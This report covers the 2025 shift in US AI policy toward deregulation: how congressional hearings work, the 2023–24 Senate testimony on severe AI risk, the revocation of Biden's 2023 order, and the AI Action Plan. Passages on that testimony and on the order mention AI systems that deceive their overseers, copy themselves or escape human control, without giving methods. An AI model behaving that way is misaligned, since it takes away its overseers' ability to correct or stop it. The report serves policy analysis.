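# The 2025 turn to deregulation in US AI policy and what became of safety testimony in Congress

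## How Congress hears experts, and whom it heard on AI in 2023 and 2024

In 2025 the United States government shifted its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from managing risk to an innovation-first approach that favored deregulation, faster building and competition with China. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to work out how to test such models. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration published an AI Action Plan and backed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The shift also affected whom congressional committees invited and which bills they took up.

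In this report, safety testimony means testimony mainly about severe harm from advanced AI and how to prevent it. These harms include AI helping people build weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Senators heard a fair amount of such testimony in 2023 and 2024. Congress then heard less of it for a time, and although the warnings had returned by December 2026, it had still passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Judging what changed in 2025 takes some knowledge of how witnesses come to testify and who testified before then.

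### How a hearing works

Witnesses testify before congressional committees only by invitation. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides what the committee will take up, and committee staff look for witnesses and often interview them beforehand. Committees generally try to include a range of views, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, but they are free to invite only people with a particular point of view.

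The minority party has a formal right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but it almost never uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the House version of the rule as a "backstop" because the majority, knowing the minority could demand an extra day, normally negotiates and agrees to some minority witnesses. The number depends on custom. In a guide for members, House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) noted that some House committees gave the minority a third of the witness places and others gave it one place per panel. Under either custom, a panel of three or four usually has one minority witness, and the rest are majority witnesses. Even if the minority does force an extra day, the chair picks the date, and a House committee alone decides whether testimony is pertinent. A witness list is therefore better evidence of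 what a chair wanted on the record than of what experts in the field believe.

Senate witnesses generally file a written statement at least a day ahead and then summarize it aloud in a few minutes. Senators take turns asking questions, usually alternating between the parties and often working from questions drafted by staff. Afterwards they can send further questions for written answers, according to a second Congressional Research Service guide, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The written part can be much longer than the spoken part. After the first big AI hearing, in May 2023, four senators sent written questions to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), runs to nearly 1,500 pages, and one report from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200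 of them. A group that doesn't testify can therefore still get its paper into the record, though probably few senators read that far.

### The path of a bill

A hearing does not make law, and a bill can advance without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual process. A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair chooses which get attention. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

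In the House, majority leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, any member can hold up a bill by threatening to prolong debate, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The Senate can act at once by unanimous consent, but only if no senator objects. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Each Congress lasts two years. The 118th covered 2023 and 2024, and the 119th covers 2025 and 2026. A bill that has not become law by the end of its Congress dies, and its sponsors must start again.

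Most bills die in committee. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) counted about 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past the committee stage between 2017 and 2023. The Senate numbers its bills in sequence, and the numbers in the 118th Congress had passed 4,700 by the end of July 2024. If that Congress was typical, roughly one Senate bill in nine gets past committee. Even among bills the House had already passed, more than half got no action in the Senate.

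However, language from a failed bill can still become law as part of a larger package, such as the annual defense bill. Volden and Wiseman used text analysis to trace such language. Among Senate bills that got past committee, the number that became law this way rose from 36 in the 2017–2018 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2022 Congress. A modest technical bill with support in both parties often has a better chance of becoming law as part of must-pass legislation than through a vote of its own.

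### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law had begun a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI." Democrats held the Senate, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The two men worked together unusually closely, and several colleagues remarked on it.

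Altman opened the first hearing, on May 16, 2023, by asking for regulation. He suggested that the government might require licenses and tests before companies could develop or release models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, an approach IBM called "precision regulation." Rules about uses suit harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring software. They do much less about a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen, because that danger exists as soon as the model is available, whatever its intended use.

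Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry's methods, raised a different concern at the same hearing. He thought machines with general human-level intelligence might be 50 years off, but he worried that existing systems were both unreliable and persuasive, and that companies were asking the public to trust them. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and eventually a neutral international body for AI safety modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators of both parties who liked the idea of a new federal agency for AI.

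Congress heard its fullest testimony on severe AI risk on July 25, 2023. The three witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research underlies much of modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The hearing record, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is probably the best single document of safety testimony before the 2025 turn to deregulation.

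Amodei focused his few minutes of testimony on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that most people lack to make such weapons. AI tools at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of chips, fund the science of measuring what models can do, and require a series of tests, including some by outside parties and government security experts, before any new model was released to the public.

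Bengio testified about loss of control. He said that he and many other leading researchers had cut their estimates of how long machines would take to match human intelligence, from decades or centuries to a few years or decades, and that a few years would be too little time to prepare. He wanted licenses for developers, independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. Since no regulation would be perfect, he also wanted secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to work on defenses against rogue AI. He argued that the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

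Russell explained why a capable system might become uncontrollable. A machine that pursues a fixed objective will pursue it even if its designers specified it badly, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The problem is worse with large language models, because they learn by imitating human text and nobody knows what objectives they pick up in the process. Russell told Senator Marsha Blackburn that the industry was not mature enough to regulate itself. He supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international one. He also proposed specific rules, including a mandatory "kill switch" for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and recalls of products that break the rules.

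Blumenthal had clearly read the written statements. He opened with extinction, said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and proposed licenses for companies engaged in high-risk development. Yet most of the first round of questions concerned other subjects. Blumenthal asked about the coming election, Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, Amy Klobuchar asked about scams and deepfakes, and Blackburn raised privacy and how few women appeared on Spotify's country playlists. These were reasonable questions, but even with three witnesses warning of catastrophe, members tended to ask about harms their constituents already knew.

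By the third hearing, on September 12, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted principles for a bill. *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists among them licensing for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and legal liability for developers. Microsoft president Brad Smith backed licensing for the most advanced models and asked for "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure, so that people could shut it off. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much less supportive and told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, also testified.

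The subcommittee then held one hearing on journalism and one on election deepfakes before returning to the larger risks on September 17, 2024, with a panel of insiders. The witnesses, whose testimony Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript* for Tech Policy Press, included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff. Toner's main point was that people in Washington tended to hear talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the companies were seriously trying to build it and many of their own staff thought it could be close and very dangerous. Toner asked for transparency requirements on the leading developers, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise inside government. This list was shorter than Bengio's and did not include a licensing regime.

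### Who dominated the hearings?

The most detailed study of the series, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), is critical of it. Leach analyzed all six hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, into themes to find beliefs about AI that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up.

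Leach found three such beliefs. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools could not yet help cure cancer but might one day; Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among the technology's productive uses, without that qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable, as in the genie remark, which Booker had also made in his own words. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building something that carries American values and that heavy regulation would be at odds with how the country does things. In Leach's account, these beliefs together make present harms seem worth accepting and strong regulation seem futile or un-American.

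The charge of industry dominance rests partly on a head count, and the paper's count is inconsistent. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants and refers the reader to an appendix, but the appendix lists 21 people. The breakdown below uses the appendix's labels.

| Hearing | Labeled tech industry only | Mixed or former tech-industry label | No tech-industry label |
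|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Altman, Montgomery | Marcus | |
| Principles for Regulation | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
| Legislating on AI | Dally, Smith | | Hartzog |
| The Future of Journalism | | | Coffey, Jarvis, LeGeyt, Lynch |
| Election Deepfakes | Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | | Scanlan |
| Insiders' Perspectives | | Mitchell, Saunders, Toner | Harris |

Eight of the 21 have only a tech-industry label. Three more (Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher) have a current industry label alongside another one, which makes eleven, and the former insiders Toner and Saunders bring the total to thirteen. The industry share is therefore 38, 52 or 62 percent, depending on which groups are counted. Only the widest definition comes close to ten in sixteen, and it counts as industry voices several people who had come to criticize the industry. Leach's claim that participants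 "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry seems too strong.

Leach illustrates each belief with quotations but does not report how often it came up, so the paper is better evidence that these beliefs were present than that they prevailed. Leach also seems to go too far in writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal did dismiss the idea of a pause, but he proposed licensing at the same hearing, and Altman had proposed it two months earlier. A license that the government can refuse limits a company's power, whatever Altman's motives for suggesting it.

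Leach's point about who was missing is better supported. The appendix lists no trade union, civil rights organization or consumer group, and its only civil society label, given to the policy adviser David Evan Harris, includes the word "formerly." Leach also distrusts speculative claims about what AI will one day do, and regards them as a way of drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. Bengio's and Russell's warnings were claims of that kind. Someone who shares Leach's view could therefore regret much of the safety testimony as well as the salesmanship, while a person who takes loss of control seriously could consider these the most useful AI hearings Congress had held.

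The series was a high point for testimony about severe risk, and the 2025 witness lists look quite different. Five of the series' 21 witnesses (Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders) gave safety testimony in a fairly strict sense, and Altman came close, even though two of the six sessions were on journalism and deepfakes. Some of the strongest requests for mandatory testing came from the heads of AI companies, so industry's prominence did not keep severe risk out of the hearings.

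### What the 118th Congress left behind

Members introduced many bills. IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, observed that in its bills the new Congress seemed to acknowledge, in a scattered way, both existential risks and the near-term risks that had occupied the previous Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms from suits over what their users post. Hawley presented it as a way to guarantee Americans their day in court. The two senators' licensing principles were much more ambitious, and nothing like them reached a committee vote in that Congress.

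The bills that did advance came through a different committee. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee, under Maria Cantwell, Democrat of Washington, approved ten AI bills in a single markup, nearly all by voice vote, as the official list from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) records. Three of them bore most directly on safety and accountability:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, with a mandate to develop voluntary standards and testing. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it.
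- The VET AI Act would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, draw up voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check AI companies' claims.
- The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from John Thune, Republican of South Dakota, and Klobuchar, would have made companies disclose and report on "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide on jobs, credit or housing. Companies deploying "critical-impact" systems would have had to carry out detailed risk assessments.

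The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) concluded that only one of the ten, a bill against nonconsensual intimate images, would change substantive law. That understates the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which by Mintz's own summary contained disclosure and reporting obligations, but the general point is fair. At the hearings, Bengio and Amodei had asked for licenses or for tests that a model must pass before release, and none of the three bills contained either. Even the Thune–Klobuchar bill based its duties on what a system is used for, which is closer to what IBM had asked for than to a capability threshold.

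The committee was also divided over the danger. Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican, won several amendments to the Future of AI Innovation Act, including one to stop federal agencies from telling developers to design AI "in an equitable way." In remarks quoted by the newsletter Transformer, he called the existential dangers "all theoretical," accused AI entrepreneurs of talking up their products as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and warned against handicapping American companies in a race with China. This was the view of the committee's minority in 2024, but Cruz took over as chair in January 2025.

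The timing did not help the bills. The committee had pulled some of them from a markup planned for May, the law firm DLA Piper noted. When it finally voted, the Senate was about to leave for its August recess, with an election in November. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, talked of attaching AI provisions to a funding bill in September or the defense bill in December, a route by which many other measures had passed. This Congress also passed few laws of any kind. By late October it had enacted 106, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows* (2024), about half as many as its predecessor at the same point, while House members alone had introduced more than 10,000 bills.

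None of the safety and accountability bills became law. The *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* from the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, counts more than 150 bills in the 118th Congress that would have regulated AI or studied how to, none of which was enacted. The Thune–Klobuchar bill lapsed with the others, five months after clearing committee without a recorded vote against it, and the two senators did not return with a new draft until the second half of 2026.

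## The White House changes course, January to July 2025

Congress had passed no AI safety law, so the main federal duty on developers of the largest AI models came from Biden's executive order, which the next president could revoke without a vote. After Trump revoked it, the government continued some of its testing work, described as national security work.

### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, seven weeks after senators heard about the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing principles. The order, published by the White House as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered civil rights, jobs, privacy and many other subjects. Its strongest safety provision directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model."

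The term covered models trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). A model also had to be very good at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. Biden's order gave the examples of helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the definition.

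Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance was out, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. Loss of control, which Bengio and Russell had testified about in July 2023, had thus entered federal policy by October, at least as something companies had to report on.

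Commerce was to decide which models were large enough to be covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

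Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense. He therefore did not need a vote in Congress, but a later president could end the rule just as easily. The rule was also much weaker than what Bengio or Amodei had asked for. It required companies to disclose their test results but gave the government no power to stop a release, even if the results were alarming.

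### What ended on January 20 and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20 by signing the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is 59th on the list of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism," but gave no reason specific to AI.

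The revocation ended the Commerce Department's mandate to collect reports from developers. Developers no longer had a duty under the order to tell the government what they were training or what their tests had found, and the order's computing thresholds also lapsed.

Revoking Biden's order did not automatically cancel what agencies had done during more than a year of carrying it out. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published as the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told three senior advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law," and grant whatever exemptions they could until they had finished. Trump also gave the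 White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

The Defense Production Act also remained in force, so a later president could demand reports again. A separate Biden order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until July 23, 2025, according to the US Code notes that CounselStack reproduces. The AI Safety Institute also kept operating. It had signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for access to their models, according to the news report *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Those agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting duty.

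Trump's later account of the revocation is a little misleading. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December order against state AI laws, he wrote that he had used Order 14179 to revoke his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry." The revocation came three days before Order 14179, whose working sections deal with cleaning up after it and planning a replacement. "Paralyze" is also a strong word for a duty to file reports, though Biden's order did much more than that and the administration objected to it as a whole.

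### Dominance as the policy

Order 14179 is just over a page long in the Federal Register. Its one-sentence policy section makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The first guiding principle in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked, was that AI must be safe and secure. In Trump's order, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order, and the word "risk" does not appear.

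The sentence set the standard for the review. Officials deciding whether to keep a piece of Biden-era guidance had to consider whether it stood in the way of American dominance. They could still defend testing by arguing that an unsafe product would hurt American companies or that national security required testing, but preventing harm was no longer a sufficient reason in itself.

Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Before they finished, Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

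Vance's four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would look after workers. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* reported that later in the speech he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" but added that safety concerns would not all go "out the window."

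The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. An unnamed White House official told NPR that signing would be "inappropriate" before Trump's own plan was ready (Connecticut Public, 2025). Britain also declined. A spokesman for the prime minister said the text did not sufficiently address national security and the challenge AI poses to it, according to PBS. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so the United States was not alone in shifting its vocabulary from safety to security. A government could make that shift and still be concerned about dangerous models.

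### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards." Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation."

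CAISI would stay within NIST, serve as industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. This was close to what the old institute had been doing, but with a new limit on subject matter, as CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

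The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. An evaluator can show that a model helps a novice with a step in making a toxin, but it is much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape its operators' control, and the warnings Congress heard in 2023 were largely about future models. The words "such as" leave CAISI room to study other dangers, including loss of control, but the statement doesn't instruct the staff to do so.

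CAISI would also examine foreign rivals' AI systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior," and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task is odd for a testing body, because measuring how dangerous models are may well produce evidence in favor of regulation.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It was signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. The administration had received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, and the law firm Katten counted over 90 recommended policy actions in the plan. The plan has no legal force of its own, but it sets out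 how the president wants agencies to use the powers and money they already have.

It has three parts, which its authors call pillars:

- **Innovation.** Agencies would find and repeal rules that hinder AI, promote its use in government and industry, and fund research. The plan also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden.
- **Infrastructure.** Data centers would get faster environmental permits and access to federal land, and the government would support a larger electricity grid and more chip factories.
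- **International diplomacy and security.** The government would export American AI to allies, tighten controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to rivals, and resist burdensome rules in bodies such as the United Nations.

The innovation pillar encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but lets developers decide whether to release them. This is in tension with the plan's later passages on weapons, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. The same pillar calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

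#### State rules and federal money

Weeks after the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, America's AI Action Plan proposed using federal funding to pressure states instead. It says AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds," but that the federal government should also not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan does not define "burdensome" or "prudent."

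The recommended actions are narrower than that sentence suggests. As far as existing law allowed, agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit an award if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under a 1934 statute. None of these actions blocked any state law. A state that received little discretionary AI money had little to lose, though a legislature unsure which programs counted might well have been cautious. CSET connected the passage with the failed moratorium and left open whether an executive branch effort would meet the same resistance.

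#### The safety work that remained

In the passage closest to the safety testimony of 2023, near its end, America's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ..." including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for these dangers in partnership with their developers. Agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to do the work and keep the tests up to date. The plan also gives a competitive reason for the evaluations: because American models lead, the dangers found in them probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have.

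The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposes a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attacks. These are central topics in AI safety research, but the plan's stated purpose is to let the government use AI more fully, since unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

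The biosecurity section has the firmest language. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen the sequences and the customers. The plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." Agencies would also work with industry on a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The administration was willing to impose a requirement because of a danger that AI might increase, but it placed the requirement on laboratories and asked nothing comparable of AI developers.

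Among its smaller items, the plan calls for a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats, and for adding AI failures to the government's incident response playbooks. It also suggests that regulators "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. The law firm Steptoe thought this could allow test results to inform regulation, particularly if they revealed risks that existing rules could address.

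### Was safety dropped or recast as security?

The word "safety" appears in the plan's three pillars only as part of the phrase "safety-critical," according to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). This is striking because the technology's makers had asked Congress for mandatory safety tests two years before. But much of the subject survived under other names, so counting the word doesn't show how much the plan addresses safety.

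| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | CAISI's tasks, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developers must report test results | Voluntary evaluations | Evaluations with developers; screening of DNA orders |
| Cyberattacks | Developers must report test results | Voluntary evaluations | Evaluations with developers |
| Models evading human control | Part of the definition of covered models; developers must report tests of self-replication | Not named | Not named as a danger; research on "control" |
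| Bias and discrimination | A guiding principle | Not named | Remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework |

"Recast as security" fairly describes what happened to the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. The government still regarded these dangers as real and near, and still assigned people to measure them. The plan adopts almost everything Amodei asked for in 2023 on chips and measurement, but omits the mandatory tests before release that he also wanted.

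The plan gave less attention to loss of control, which Biden's order had named as a danger in its own right. The nearest equivalents in the plan are a research program aimed at reliable military use and a line in the introduction about monitoring for "emerging and unforeseen risks." Either could cover a model that deceives the people in charge of it, but no agency had the task of looking for one among American models.

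The loss of the reporting duty was probably the largest change. After January 2025, the federal government learned about the dangers of a new American model mainly if its developer agreed to cooperate. Developers had reasons to cooperate, including access to government expertise on weapons. But a voluntary system is weakest when a company has something to hide or is in a hurry. A June 2026 executive order on early access to new models also described its framework as voluntary. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists three orders that Trump signed alongside the plan. They dealt with AI exports, data center permits and "woke AI" in government, and none was about testing frontier models.

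Several groups that worried about severe risk were still fairly pleased with the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the sections on frontier risks, interpretability and evaluation. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, praised the parts on incident response and reliable defense systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, likened the planned evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. That comparison goes too far, because the FDA can keep a new drug off the market and nothing in the plan gives evaluators that power over AI models.

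### The case for speed and the replies to it

The administration defended these changes first by pointing to the harm of delay. Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations," and the plan repeats his words. If AI brings new medicines and higher productivity, each year of delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. But the plan also lists distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons industries such as health care adopt AI slowly, which implies that some rules would speed up adoption.

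Competition with China made the argument urgent. The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or its importance. The critics in the NPR report did not deny the rivalry either, but they drew a different conclusion. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies granted that some worry about overregulation was justified, but warned that if the United States left global discussions of AI safety, China could take its place. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, thought the country risked losing the benefits of cooperation.

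The third argument concerned small firms. Vance promised not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students" and said that under Europe's privacy law, smaller companies face endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised him for opposing barriers to developers of all sizes. Business groups had a real grievance, since a large company can spread the cost of a legal department over far more customers. But that grievance is a poor argument against the reporting duty that Trump had revoked, because few startups, and no ordinary graduate student, would train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The complaint has more force against the lower threshold for biological models, which might have covered some smaller laboratories.

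Vance also suggested that large incumbents who ask for safety rules may want protection from competitors. The suspicion was reasonable, since senators had heard Altman and Amodei ask for such rules. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, agreed in *Emergency blog post*, written soon after the speech, that governments should be wary of industry capture. He read Vance as possibly open to light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, and he expected security, which he called in some respects "the new safety," to keep support in both parties. But he objected that big technology companies were not the only ones warning of serious near-term dangers, and that company leaders were still raising the alarm even though they had little incentive to do so under this administration.

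## Who testified at the 2025 hearings on AI competition and regulation

Congress's interest in AI shifted much as the administration's did. At most of the main 2025 hearings, members asked how the United States could stay ahead of China, where the power for data centers would come from, and whether states should regulate AI at all. Committees mostly invited executives, lawyers and policy analysts to testify.

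The table covers ten hearings and omits many others. *AI on the Hill*, from the law firm Freshfields, counted six significant ones in April alone, on subjects including classrooms and medical devices. The majority invited all witnesses not named in the last column, except where there is no clear party split.

| Date and committee | Title | Witnesses | Minority witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, House Judiciary (antitrust subcommittee) | Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition | Joseph Coniglio (Information Technology & Innovation Foundation), Jessica Melugin (Competitive Enterprise Institute), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Alvaro Bedoya (Federal Trade Commission) | Probably Bedoya |
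| April 9, House Energy and Commerce | Converting Energy into Intelligence | Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project), Manish Bhatia (Micron), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), David Turk (former deputy energy secretary) | Probably Turk |
| May 8, Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | No clear split |
| May 21, House Energy and Commerce (commerce subcommittee) | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce), Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute) | Probably Kak |
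| June 4, House Energy and Commerce (communications subcommittee) | AI in the Everyday | Chip Pickering (INCOMPAS), Ronnie Vasishta (Nvidia), Jim Shea (DeepSig), Asad Ramzanali (Vanderbilt University) | Probably Ramzanali |
| June 5, House Oversight | The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Bhavin Shah (Moveworks), Linda Miller (TrackLight), Thierer, Bruce Schneier (Harvard) | Schneier |
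| June 25, House China committee | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) | No clear split |
| September 16, Senate Judiciary (crime subcommittee) | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots | Three parents (Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and "Jane Doe"), Robbie Torney (Common Sense Media), Mitch Prinstein (American Psychological Association) | No clear split |
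| September 17, House Oversight (cybersecurity subcommittee) | Shaping Tomorrow | Kinsey Fabrizio (Consumer Technology Association), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | Turner Lee |
| September 18, House Judiciary (AI subcommittee) | AI at a Crossroads | David Bray (Stimson Center), Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Thierer, Neil Richards (Washington University) | Richards |

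Some entries in the last column are better supported than others. The House Oversight Committee labels its minority witnesses, including Schneier in *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For September 18, the law firm Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) names Thierer, Frazier and Bray as the Republican witnesses, which leaves Richards as the minority witness. The entries marked "probably" rest on the witnesses' backgrounds. Turk and Ramzanali had served in the Biden administration, Kak runs an institute critical of the large technology companies, and Bedoya was a Democratic commissioner whom Trump had recently dismissed. Bedoya's appearance was a surprise, according to Freshfields. The witness list in the hearing record on POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has only Coniglio and Melugin, but the follow-up questions also went to Bedoya and Chilson.

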